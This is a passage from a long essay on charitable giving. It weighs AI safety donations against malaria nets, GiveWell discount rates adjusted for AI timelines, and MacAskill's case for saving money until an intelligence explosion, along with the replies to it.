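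Even people who value future generations have reason to doubt the larger sum. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that the long-run population depends on how many children people choose to have. A child saved by a net may have children and grandchildren. In the simplest case, where each generation stays in proportion to the one before, saving one person in eight billion makes every later generation larger by one part in eight billion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in eight billion has the same effect in expectation. Counting future people then multiplies the value of nets and AI work equally, so AI work is again only 4.4 times as good. If land or energy limits the population instead, other births will eventually make up for the child's death, but not for extinction.

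The expected number of future people also depends on later dangers. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to survive only about four more centuries after this one. For humanity to last the billions of years Bostrom describes, the risk must fall almost to zero and stay there. Many people who favor AI work expect aligned superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers, but a donor who doubts this should count far fewer future people.

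### Why a high estimate may deserve little trust

Karnofsky developed his objection to calculations like these in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant with three online reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the safer choice, although its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score, then 3.66. Under this formula, three five-star reviews give a beer a rating of about 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it about 4.70.

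The imaginary reviews serve as a prior, or what someone believes before seeing the evidence. For charities, Karnofsky proposed averaging the prior and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. Each gets a weight of one divided by its variance, the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible values spread.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the donor looks at any estimates, she expects a good charity to save one life with $10,000, with a standard deviation of one. The estimate for AI work is eight lives, but its error has a standard deviation of eight. The variances are 1 and 64, so the estimate gets only 1/65 of the weight, and the adjusted figure is 1 + 7/65, or about 1.1 lives. The estimate for nets is 1.8 lives, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it gets 80% of the weight. The adjusted figure for nets is about 1.6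 lives, which is now higher than the figure for AI work.

In Karnofsky's model, a larger claim can be worth less than a smaller one. The prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of one, and a claim of size X has an error that is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so a Pascal's mugger gains nothing by promising more.

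Critics replied that the prior determines the result. In the donor's case, eight lives is seven standard deviations above what she expected, so she was already practically certain that no charity could do that well. If she gives her prior a standard deviation of four instead, the AI estimate gets a fifth of the weight and AI work moves ahead again, with an adjusted figure of 2.4 lives against about 1.8 for nets.

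The critics are right about this, and Karnofsky said that nobody has the data to settle which prior to use. But even the more generous prior reduces the advantage of AI work from 4.4 times to about 1.3 times. A donor should also check whether the person who made the estimate has already lowered it to allow for doubt. If so, adjusting it again would make the same correction twice. Karnofsky didn't think the adjustment ruled out charities that work on existential risk, but he wanted them to show that they were likely to make a difference, and not rely only on how much is at stake.

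### Tiny probabilities

If a calculation counts 10²³ future people, even an extremely small chance of preventing extinction does more expected good than buying bed nets. A writer named Matthews objected to this argument for charities that work on AI risk. Matthews didn't believe anyone could tell whether such a charity improved the odds of survival by one in a hundred million billion or by a vastly smaller amount, yet the argument depended on the difference. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) agrees that this kind of argument is shaky, but replies that people worried about AI seldom use it and don't need it.

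People who think the danger from AI is large don't need to assume that humanity will settle other stars to support work on it. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts existential risk from AI at about 10% this century. Anyone who agrees with him has an ordinary reason to want somebody to work on reducing that risk.

The chance that one donor makes the difference is still tiny. In the illustration, spending $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, so giving $10,000 has a one in a billion chance. Beckstead's comparison with voting is a fair reply to anyone who objects to all long odds. But people can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results, while the donor's one in a billion could easily be one in a hundred billion.

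Nets can also fail to save anyone. If the deaths they prevent occur independently, $10,000 of nets has about a one-in-six chance of preventing none. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping somebody can reasonably accept those odds and refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of helping, although she is then no longer choosing by expected value alone.

### Whether more money still helps

Donors may already have funded the best AI safety projects. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on reducing existential risk over the next few decades. Additional money might then do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion. If the estimate of $1,250 per life was right for the first billion, later donors would pay $12,500 to $125,000 per life.

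Another common assumption is that every doubling of total spending reduces the risk by the same amount. An extra dollar then does half as much good once the total has doubled. Starting from $1,250 per life, AI work would lose its advantage over nets once total spending reached 4.4 times its starting level. That may happen soon if people who got rich from AI start giving their money away. The post's author replied that AI safety is too young a field to have an obvious stock of easy projects that donors will use up first.

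Nets also get less cost-effective as funding grows. In a hypothetical GiveWell example, the first $1 million goes to areas with the most malaria and saves lives for $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves lives for $8,000 each. GiveWell expects to direct close to $1 billion or more in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. So the donor needs to know what the next dollar will do in each field, and past averages may mislead her about both.

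Kaufman thinks the coming wealth is a reason to give to AI work now, because early donations can build organizations that will spend the later money well. If those organizations succeed, a small gift could do much more good than in the illustration. But he also sees many projects that mainly need dedicated people to start them, and donations can't replace those people.

### Whether AI work can do harm

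All of these calculations assume that AI work lowers the risk, but it may sometimes raise it. People who worried about AI helped found and fund companies that build it, and may have brought the danger closer. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* argues that nobody should start a career in the field without a theory of why safety work has done harm and how to avoid doing more.

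Suppose that $1 billion has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only 0.002 points, so saving a life costs $6,250, slightly more than with nets. If the money were more likely to raise the risk than lower it, giving it would be worse than giving nothing.

Counting future generations multiplies the harm a project might do as well as the benefit. A donor who accepts Bostrom's numbers can almost ignore how much a project reduces existential risk, but she has to be right that it doesn't increase it. She could look for projects with no obvious way to backfire. Kaufman's early warning system is a good candidate, since detecting a new pandemic sooner could save many lives and is unlikely to help anyone build a more dangerous AI.

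## The case that near-term charity keeps its value

The comparison with AI work relied on an estimate that nets save one life per $5,500, or 1.8 lives for the donor's $10,000. That estimate may overstate the value of nets if transformative AI is close. Mousa concedes that global health philanthropy has mostly assumed that the future will resemble the past.

Defenders of near-term charity reply that a short AI timeline weakens the case for some charities far more than others, depending on their payoff delay, the time between a donation and its benefits. An AI transition in 2034 can't undo a benefit that arrived in 2028, but it may cancel one due in 2045. A donor who funds pills that raise children's earnings in adulthood can therefore have much more reason to worry about a short timeline than one who funds bed nets.

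### When the benefits arrive

Nets deliver their benefits quickly. Most countries with a lot of malaria distribute them every 36 months, and many nets wear out sooner. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that in the Democratic Republic of the Congo more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a distribution, around 50% two years later, and about 20% after three years. For a $96 million grant covering four countries, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* counts only 1.2 to 1.6 years of effective protection per net. Assuming three years of benefits is therefore cautious, because it probably overstates how long they are exposed to AI.

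But the nets also take time to reach families. GiveWell recommended the $96 million grant in December 2024 for distributions from June 2025 to December 2026. Its $276 million grant, announced in 2026 and the largest it has ever made, pays for nets that families will receive from 2027 through 2029. This wait probably adds a year or two to the delay.

Infant vaccines protect for longer than nets do, but most of the deaths they prevent would have happened in early childhood, so their benefit also comes mostly within a few years.

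Cash transfers benefit recipients for about a decade, with the largest gains first. The charity GiveDirectly sends poor households in Africa a single transfer of about $1,000. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), recipients spend 57% of the money in the first year and save or invest the rest. In Kenya, the transfer raises consumption by $278 per person in the first year, $84 in the second and $14 in the tenth. The gains may last longer. GiveDirectly says early results from one study show recipients still spending about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later, but GiveWell gives these results little weight until other researchers have reviewed them.

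The benefits of deworming come much more slowly. The pills clear intestinal worms from schoolchildren, who may then earn more as adults. The main evidence is a trial in Kenya that followed children for about 20 years after treatment. GiveWell doubts the true effect is as large as the trial found. Its best guess is that deworming raises income by about 1.4%, starting eight years after treatment and lasting 40 years. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen subtracted another 10% in case the gains fade over a working life.

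A research program can be even slower. A search for a new malaria drug might help nobody for fifteen years and then save lives for decades.

### GiveWell's discount rate

Evaluators deal with delay by using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce the value of later benefits. GiveWell's rate is 4%. A gain in income ten years from now then counts for 68% of the same gain today, and one 40 years from now for 21%. GiveWell (2020) explains in an internal note that the 4% is the sum of three parts:

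- 1.7% for rising incomes. People will probably be richer later, and GiveWell assumes that the same percentage increase in consumption does less for someone richer.
- 0.9% for compounding benefits. People who get less stress or better nutrition early can build on it.
- 1.4% for upheaval. Something may happen that stops the benefits from arriving, such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy.

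The first part is (η − 1) × g, where g is the yearly growth in consumption and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. GiveWell used 3% growth and an η of 1.59, which gives 0.59 × 3%, or about 1.8%, close to its figure of 1.7%. The other two parts are judgment calls. James Snowden, the researcher who did most of the work, chose the 1.4%. His colleague Caitlin McGugan preferred a total rate of 6% but considered 4% reasonable.

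GiveWell applied the discount rate mainly to income and did not discount averted deaths at all. So even before considering AI, the rate hardly affected the main benefit of malaria nets.

GiveWell still used 4% in its analysis of GiveDirectly, last updated in October 2025. The research group Rethink Priorities, which GiveWell had asked to check the rate, recommended 4.3% in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023), mostly because it expected slightly faster growth. It kept the 1.4% for upheaval, noting that organizations linked to effective altruism had estimated the yearly existential risk at anywhere from 0.1% to 2.3%. By then GiveWell was discounting health benefits too, but only for upheaval. Joshi, of the charity analysts SoGive, tentatively proposed 4.8%, which would lower the value of deworming by about 15%.

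*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) collects three evaluations of Rethink Priorities' report. The evaluators generally agreed with GiveWell that a benefit doesn't matter less merely because it comes later. They disagreed about how to discount health.

### Adding AI to the rate

Any allowance for AI belongs in the 1.4% for upheaval. In 2022, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI stands for transformative AI) argued that this figure was far too low for anyone who trusted the forecasts of people who study AI.

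The post starts from a median, the date by which a forecaster thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose the median is T years away and the chance of arrival, x, is the same every year. The chance of getting through all T years without it is then one half, so (1 − x)^T = 1/2, which gives

x = 1 − 2^(−1/T)

In August 2022, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2040, 18 years away, which the formula converts to a 3.8% chance per year. A survey of 738 experts by the research group AI Impacts had a median of 2059, 37 years away, which converts to 1.9% per year. Both figures are above the 1.4% that was also supposed to cover wars, coups and everything else.

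To get a new discount rate from Cotra's median, the post subtracted 1.4% from 3.8% and rounded the difference of 2.4 percentage points up to 3, to allow for other kinds of upheaval. Adding this to GiveWell's 4% rate gave 7%, which cuts the value of deworming by about 45%. For the survey, the post used a rate of 5%, which cuts the value by 19%.

Some people now have much shorter timelines than Cotra had then. Conrad sees at least an even chance of transformative AI within one to six years. If the median is five years, x (the annual chance of transformative AI) is 12.9%, and the post's method gives a discount rate of about 16%. If the income gains run from year 8 to year 48, deworming is worth about 86% less at that rate than at 4%.

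The author admits that the post's method is naive, because few people think AI is equally likely to arrive in every year. The author also doesn't insist that GiveWell adopt Cotra's forecast and would accept it having long timelines, but wants GiveWell to say so and give its reasons.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, once asked GiveWell how its recommendations would change if he cared only about the next five years, or discounted future benefits by roughly 10% a year. A staff member replied that the higher rate would lower the estimates for all four top charities, but she didn't expect the list to change. The rate would lower the estimates for deworming more, but no deworming charity was on the list.

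The list holds up because most of these charities' benefits come from preventing deaths. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, a December 2025 review of its own work, later income makes up only 20–30% of the benefits across the four charities.

The nets it funded in Nigeria are near the top of that range, with 30% of their benefits coming from later income and 70% from preventing deaths. GiveWell estimated that these nets do 15 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to poor people. If AI wiped out all the income gains and nothing else, the nets would still do about 10.5 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. That is more than the six times at which GiveWell (2023), in an overview last updated in September 2026, says it will fund a program.

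### How much survives

A simple model can compare these charities directly. Suppose that the chance of a transition is the same every year, and that a transition immediately ends all the benefits of earlier donations. The second assumption is deliberately harsh, because it treats a cure for malaria, the end of the world and an economy in which wages no longer matter as the same event.

With a median of T years, a benefit due in year t has a chance of 2^(−t/T) of arriving. If the median is five years, the chance is 87% after one year, 76% after two and 66% after three. Averaged over the whole three years, protection from a net keeps 82% of its value. For a benefit that runs evenly from year a to year b, the average is

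T × (2^(−a/T) − 2^(−b/T)) / ((b − a) × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table gives the share of each benefit that survives. The cash row uses GiveWell's year-by-year estimates for Kenya, and the periods for vaccines and research are illustrations.

| Benefit | Median of 5 years | Median of 18 years | Median of 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, three years of protection starting at once | 82% | 94% | 97% |
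| Nets, the same protection starting two years after the gift | 62% | 87% | 94% |
| Infant vaccines, five years of benefits | 72% | 91% | 95% |
| Cash, fading over ten years | 74% | 91% | 95% |
| Drug research, lives saved in years 15 to 35 | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Deworming, higher income in years 10 to 50 | 4% | 35% | 58% |

If the median time until the AI transition is 37 years, a donor loses little by ignoring AI when she chooses between nets, vaccines and cash. But if it is five years, she should expect deworming to achieve almost nothing, because the transition will probably come before the children start work. Using GiveWell's dates for the income gains, years 8 to 48, raises the deworming figures by only one to three percentage points.

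The table implies that deworming loses 65% of its value, while the 2022 post put the loss at about 45% with a median of 18 years. The table's figure is higher because it starts from undiscounted benefits. The 2022 post used GiveWell's 4% discount rate, which already removes most of the value of income 40 years away and so leaves less to lose to AI.

The wait before distribution also reduces the value of nets. With a five-year median timeline, a two-year wait lowers the surviving share of that value from 82% to 62%. A donor with a very short timeline therefore has a reason to ask a charity when it will spend her money, as well as what it will buy.

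AI puts a larger share of a lasting benefit at risk, but that doesn't make the benefit worse. Suppose the cash recipients in Kenya kept their second-year gain until year ten, as the early follow-up results suggest they might. With a five-year median, the surviving share of the benefit would fall from 74% to 61%, but the total benefit would grow so much that the amount expected to survive would rise by more than a third. A donor who looks only at the percentages in the table could choose the charity that does less good.

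### Uncertain timelines and slow arrivals

Most people are unsure which median to use, and how they average over the possibilities matters. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion post by the same author, argues that GiveWell should use a probability distribution over discount rates instead of a single rate, which gives the wrong answer for distant benefits.

Suppose the donor thinks a median of five years and a median of 37 years are equally likely to be right. She might average the two yearly chances, 12.9% and 1.9%, and use 7.4%, which would leave deworming with 14% of its value. But deworming keeps 58% of its value if the longer median is right and 4% if the shorter one is, so the correct average is about 31%. Averaging the rates first gives too little weight to the cases where AI comes late, which is when long-delayed benefits do most of their good. So even a donor who leans toward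 a short timeline should value deworming more than the first column suggests.

People have also questioned the assumption that the benefits end as soon as AI arrives. The opening post of a 2023 discussion, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health*, argued that people who expect transformative AI within ten years should be much less excited about deworming and similar programs. A commenter replied that what matters is when AI has changed the lives of the people these programs serve, which could be much later than when it arrives. With a ten-year delay and a five-year median for AI's arrival, deworming would keep 18% of its value instead of 4%.

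The commenter added that people who run such programs presumably already expect a lot of economic growth, so a boom 30 years from now might change their estimates only modestly. This is right for ordinary growth, but less convincing for the growth some people expect from AI. The scenarios in the 2022 post were a collapse or growth of at least 20% a year. At 20%, GiveWell's allowance for rising incomes would be 0.59 × 20%, or nearly 12% a year, instead of 1.7%. Deworming would then lose most of its value even if it still raised the treated children's incomes by the same percentage, because they would be rich anyway.

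That result depends heavily on η. Rethink Priorities pointed out that GiveWell uses an η of 1.59 for its discount rate but an η of 1 when it values income gains. If η is 1, a 1.4% raise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, and growth doesn't reduce its value. GiveWell's total discount rate would then fall to 2.3%, and more than half of that would be the allowance for upheaval.

### A life saved just before the transition

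The table understates the value of nets because it counts only the chance that a net prevents a death before the transition. A child saved by a net is still alive when the transition comes, and goes on living afterward unless AI kills her.

In the earlier illustration, with a 10% chance of extinction in year nine, a saved child could expect to live about 55 of the 60 years she would otherwise have. An earlier date hardly changes this. If the same risk falls in year five, she can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 years, or 91% of the 60, and if it falls in year one, 54.1. Only a much larger chance of extinction would greatly reduce the figure.

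A short timeline alone is a poor reason to think saving a child has lost its value. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years and thinks it will probably go well should value the child's life about as highly as someone who has never heard of AI. The people with good reason to value it much less are those who think extinction is likely, and they may expect superintelligence on the same date as someone who expects a good outcome.

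Such a pessimist also has a reason to prefer charities that make life better right away. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, a commenter suggested StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression, because its value depends much less on how long the people it helps go on to live. Cash transfers have the same advantage, though GiveWell rates them at 30–40% of the value of the weakest programs it would still fund. If nets are at that level and cash does 35% as much good, cash does more good than nets once the chance of extinction in year five passes about 76%. This is a rough estimate, based on valuing a child's life in proportion to its length and assuming that all the benefits of cash follow the same ten-year pattern. Few people are that pessimistic, and for the rest nets remain the better buy.

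### Children who would have lived anyway

A donor doesn't save a child who would have survived without her help, for example because AI ended malaria before the child could catch it. A commenter on the 2022 post raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, because GiveWell mostly funds programs that help people within a couple of years.

This answer works well for someone with a median timeline of 18 years, but less well for someone with a median of five. If the nets are hung two years after the gift and protect for three, the table implies a 38% chance that the transition comes before a death they would have prevented. But AI would save a child who would have died without a net only if it arrived in time, went well and reached her village immediately, so the chance that she would have been saved anyway is smaller.

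A child who receives a net might have got one from somewhere else anyway. GiveWell used to assume that only 5–10% of young children would have a net without a mass distribution. It now estimates that 25–30% would sleep under one, which reduced its estimates of the value of nets by 20–25%. It thinks half of the roughly 92 million nets in its large Congo grant would have reached people anyway. This is a serious objection to nets, but it has nothing to do with AI, and GiveWell's published cost per life already excludes these children.

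With a five-year median, a two-year wait and a 10% chance of extinction, the donor's $10,000 keeps about 62% × 91%, or 56%, of its original value. She can expect to do about as much good as saving one child today, instead of 1.8. AI work saved eight lives in the earlier illustration, so its advantage grows from 4.4 times to nearly eight times, provided it pays off before the transition. A short timeline strengthens the case for AI work, but it doesn't make nets a waste of money.

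### If AI makes lives longer

The adjustment may also be too pessimistic, because AI could give the child a longer or better life. The ten extra years that Cowen considered possible would raise her expected years of life from 54.5 to 63.5, slightly more than without AI.

Some people expect far more than ten years. When a commenter brought up life extension, the 2022 post's author suggested that the best guess for someone alive today should perhaps be over 100 years, and maybe far more. Even a small chance of a much longer life can change the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the child lives the 1,400 years in Bostrom's scenario instead of 60. That adds 0.01 × 1,340, or 13.4 years, to her expected life, which outweighs the loss from a 10% chance of extinction.

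A donor should be wary of this calculation. Nobody has shown that AI can stop aging, and the treatment would have to reach a poor village in Guinea during the child's lifetime. The 1% probability is also invented, and at 0.1% the gain shrinks to little more than a year. The argument for AI work based on 10²³ people settling the galaxy has the same weakness, because it also multiplies an enormous benefit by a guessed probability to outweigh everything else. A donor who doesn't find that argument decisive shouldn't choose nets just because a child might live 1,400 years.

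## Giving now or saving until the transition

The donor can choose when to give her $10,000 as well as what to spend it on. People with short timelines disagree about when to give. Some want to give everything away before the transition, because money may be useless afterward. Others would keep most of their money invested until the transition is under way, when they expect to have far more to give and better ways to spend it.

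### Giving while it still helps

In the forum post *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who works on cures for lung disease, argues for giving aggressively to global health now. If superintelligence arrives soon, ScienceMon reasons, it could turn out horribly, and ScienceMon won't be around to help anyone in 2040, or it could turn out wonderfully, and nobody will need the help that badly.

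Delay can be expensive on this view. Suppose the donor plans to give $1,000 a year for ten years, starting today, and her median for the transition is five years, with the same chance every year. If money is worthless after the transition, she can expect to give away only about $5,800 before it. Investing what she hasn't yet given at 5% a year after inflation raises the figure to about $6,900, well short of the $10,000 she could give today. With that median, waiting a year makes sense only if her investments grow by more than about 15%. At 5% growth, her median would have to be more than 14 years away.

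Tristan Cook's 2022 model asks a related question: how should a funder with a short timeline divide its money between fast and slow programs? A fast program, such as pain relief, does all its good in the year the funder pays for it. A slow one, such as better schooling, keeps doing good for years. In the model, the value of each year is

P(no AGI yet) × [(c × F)^α + B]

where F is that year's spending on fast programs, c measures how effective they are, and B is the benefit still coming from slow programs the funder has already paid for. An α below 1 means that each extra dollar does less than the one before. B grows when the funder spends more on slow programs and fades over time.

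In Cook's examples, the best fast program does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. When Cook moved the median date of AGI from 2040 to 2030, the best plan included more spending on fast programs.

In a simplified version with the same ratios, a slow program does one unit of good in its first year and 5% less each year after that, for a total of 20 units, while a fast program does five units at once. If the median AGI timeline is 18 years, the slow program can be expected to do about 11.6 units before AGI arrives. With a five-year median it does about 5.8, still slightly more than the fast program. The fast program does more good only when the median is below about four years. Cook meant the full model as an illustration and warned that it is sensitive to its inputs.

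The model also includes a chance, 50% in the examples, that the funder learns a year in advance that AGI is coming. The funder would then spend its remaining money on fast programs. A funder who expects such a warning has less reason to hurry, because its savings might not be wasted. But a year is short for many health programs, including GiveWell's net distributions in the Congo. Cash transfers would be easier to speed up.

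Jackson Wagner, commenting on Cook's post, wrote that the whole idea "almost seems like parody". He thought a funder who becomes convinced that AGI is around the corner should try to prepare for it, not put everything into quick improvements in welfare. When ScienceMon felt scolded, Wagner explained that he meant very large funders, and that anybody who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable. He also made an exception for people who are almost certain that AI will kill everyone, because helping people in the remaining years looks much better if nothing can prevent that.

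Wagner's objection is a version of the outweighing view, and is strong for a funder who could pay for either kind of work. It doesn't help a donor who has already chosen global health decide when to give. Cook later agreed that dumping money at the last minute is a bit silly, but still thought it reasonable to give at a higher rate and save less.

### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving's increase from $175 million to $1 billion was mainly because of the money it expects to be available for global health in later years. Its modeling suggests that health funders do the most good when effective spending is spread over time, so that the best opportunities are funded each year. If future donors will have plenty of money, a funder should spend some of its own sooner.

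GiveWell's hypothetical prices show why. Suppose that every year the first $1 million saves lives for $5,000 each, and the next $2 million saves them for $8,000 each. A funder with $1 million is the only donor this year, but next year another donor will fund the $5,000 opportunities. The funder saves 200 lives by giving now and 125 by waiting. Its money would have to grow by 60% in the meantime to save 200 lives next year. Coefficient Giving also wants charities to start hiring and expanding now, so that they can use larger donations later.

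AI came second because poor people might need less charity after a safe transition, which is the optimistic half of ScienceMon's argument. The funder called the implications for its health work "more nuanced", and two of its leaders have different timelines.

Its third reason was that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has long wanted to spend faster. Coefficient Giving now defers to that preference more than it used to.

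To spend this much, Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for health grants and will now pay about $100 to save a year of healthy life, up from about $50. It also admits that the future money depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive. In that case, some of this year's grants will have done half as much good as later ones could have. So the $1 billion is good evidence that a major funder wants to give sooner, but only weak evidence that short timelines are the reason.

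### The case for saving

Caleb Maresca answered ScienceMon by describing a future between horrible and wonderful. AI might replace nearly all human labor, so that wealth depends mostly on what people owned beforehand. Billions of people could be left without work or savings. A donor who had invested would have more to give when many more people needed it. Animals might also still need help, since a future that goes well for humans might not go well for them.

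MacAskill made a more ambitious case in July 2026, in a conversation with Tom Davidson, his colleague at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for transformative AI. According to Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he wants donors to spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than treat AGI as a deadline. The intelligence explosion is a period when AI speeds up its own development and technology advances extremely fast.

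His first reason is investment returns. He thinks a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, and that the market hasn't priced this in. His second is that donors will be able to buy AI labor. Charities today struggle to hire enough good people, but AI that can do their jobs would remove that limit. It could research computer security, defenses against biological attacks, or neglected questions in philosophy.

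The two gains multiply. As an invented example, suppose a human researcher costs $200,000 a year and AI will later do the same work for $2,000. Today $10,000 buys a twentieth of a year of research. If the money grows tenfold before then, it will buy 50 years of research, a thousand times as much. MacAskill also expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when prices are changing quickly and large institutions haven't yet adapted.

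A donor who waits will also know more. They may have a clearer idea of which dangers are real and which projects help, but that knowledge is useful only if there is still time to act on it.

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving in the meantime. He distinguishes ordinary giving, investing to give more later, and spending now so that giving during the explosion can be more effective. He says the last option "will often actually look the best". It might include setting up organizations that could use large amounts of AI labor.

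His case is much weaker for small donors, as he acknowledges. A likely reason is that a billionaire can run out of good projects to fund, while a donor with $10,000 can find an excellent use for all of it this week.

The most direct reply came from Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. A draft of MacAskill's argument had suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Carol N thought it should be 30–50%, which would still leave the donor with at least half to save.

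### How much the money will grow

For the donor with $10,000, tenfold growth would mean $100,000, enough to save about 18 lives at today's price for nets instead of 1.8. But she needs the money still to be useful when she spends it, and the price may have gone up. Waiting is better if

chance the money is still useful > (rise in the cost of doing good) ÷ (growth of the investment)

The table gives the chance she needs to break even.

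| Growth of the investment | Same cost per life | Cost per life triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year for ten years (1.63 times) | 61% | waiting always loses |
| 10 times | 10% | 30% |
| 100 times | 1% | 3% |

If MacAskill is right about returns, even someone who expects money to become useless has a strong reason to save. At ordinary returns, there is little reason to save.

Commenters on Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) disagreed about what returns to expect. One, OscarD, thought 50–100% a year was reasonable, based on the record of funds that bet on AI. He also calculated roughly that if AI, robotics and chips make up about 3% of the world's capital today and grow to nearly all of it, investors in them could make about 30 times their money.

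Dickens assumes investments return 5% a year after inflation. He argued that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more, because other investors have seen the same results and prices have already adjusted. Stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterward. Over five years, 5% annual growth turns $10,000 into about $12,800, while 50% turns it into $76,000 and 100% into $320,000.

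A reader of the Manifund post was similarly doubtful, writing that if unusually high returns were that easy to foresee, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. Manifund answered that some obvious AI investments had already beaten the market by a wide margin.

A saver has to believe that the market still underestimates AI, which is possible but hard to know. She also has to sell in time. Her gains would probably be largest in the scenarios where AI advances fastest, but those may also leave her the least time to use the money.

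### What other donors will do

High returns may not help much if other donors get them too. Carol N pointed out that many future donors already hold most of their wealth in AI companies. Suppose someone could provide half of a field's funding by giving $1 billion this year. If they wait until the money has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion. But the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, so the gift will be "a drop in a trillion-a-year bucket".

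The donor's share falls from 50% to about 1%. If impact is proportional to that share, giving now does about fifty times as much good as saving until the transition. The tenfold return makes almost no difference, because it raises everyone's wealth equally.

This depends on the other money arriving. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, is unsure it will. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he noted that during earlier booms even the wealthy tended to give only 1–1.5% a year, and that new donors can leave money in charitable accounts for as long as they like. But Carol N's conclusion holds even if much less money arrives. If the others were waiting to give $10 billion a year instead of $100 billion, the donor's share after tenfold growth would be about 9%, still far below half.

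The assumption about shares is more doubtful. It fits a field with a few excellent projects, where later donors have to settle for worse ones. It fits less well if donors can buy almost unlimited amounts of useful AI labor, because one donor's purchases then need not make another's less valuable. MacAskill acknowledges objections to his own view, including crowding out by new money and the risk that too much money attracts grifters.

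The value of donating to malaria nets depends on whether there will still be children whose lives another $5,500 could save, not on the donation's share of total funding. If new donors pay for all the cheap ways of saving lives, the remaining ways will cost more. That would be excellent for the children, and it is a reason for this donor to give before then.

Reich drew the same conclusion about timing from what AI leaders predict. If abundance is ten or twenty years away, there may soon be fewer causes that need philanthropy. He thought people who got rich from AI and believe these forecasts should be pushing their money "out the door".

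### Whether people will still be in charge

MacAskill's plan needs a period when AI can do most of the work but people still own property and make the important decisions. If AI goes from being able to do most of the work to having full control in a few weeks, the saver may never get a chance to spend the money.

Carol N was uneasy about saving until the transition even if everything went to plan, because waiting until AI is much more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded a lot like letting AI take over. Carol N would rather spend while people still have power, and named elections as one large opportunity, since about $20 billion would be spent on the American election of 2026 and the leaders in office during the intelligence explosion could matter enormously. MacAskill had put the opportunities available now at "maybe on the order of like hundreds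 of millions per year". Carol N jokingly allocated that amount in a few seconds, including $100 million to a Manifund program.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called MacAskill's position "so bonkers I cannot wrap my mind around how he got this wrong" in a passage that a commenter quoted below Carol N's post. He argued that by the time the saver is ready to give, everyone may be dead or humanity may have lost control. If things are going well, money will be plentiful and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He added that investing in AI may speed up the danger that the donations are supposed to reduce.

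Carol N traced the dispute to different views of what is at stake. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the future could still range from mediocre to wonderful, so steering toward the best outcomes can matter more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to wait, because how to steer may become clearer during the transition. In October, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor returned to the subject in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), which discusses how donors might spend money even after superintelligence arrives.

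Cook doubts that they could. He told ScienceMon that humans will most likely lose power or die out, and that most good futures also look too strange for private wealth to matter much. Wagner's view lies between Cook's and MacAskill's. He expects money to become useless eventually, but probably after a transition in which ordinary people can still influence what happens. They would know more than today's donors, but so would everyone else, and fewer problems would be neglected.

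Some work can't wait for that period, even if it comes. The commenter who quoted Mowshowitz gave the example of research on feeding people after a nuclear war, which involves building pilot factories and growing crops in simulated nuclear winter, and a thousand AI researchers can't make those crops grow a thousand times faster. New organizations also need time to find out what works and earn trust, and Carol N thinks donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. MacAskill also worries that his whole line of reasoning might fail if philanthropists can learn only through slow, real-world experience.

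A long wait also gives donors time to lose interest. MacAskill proposes that rich donors irrevocably give the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. The donor with $10,000 could put hers in a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, but nothing would force her to distribute it.

### Investing on behalf of the poor

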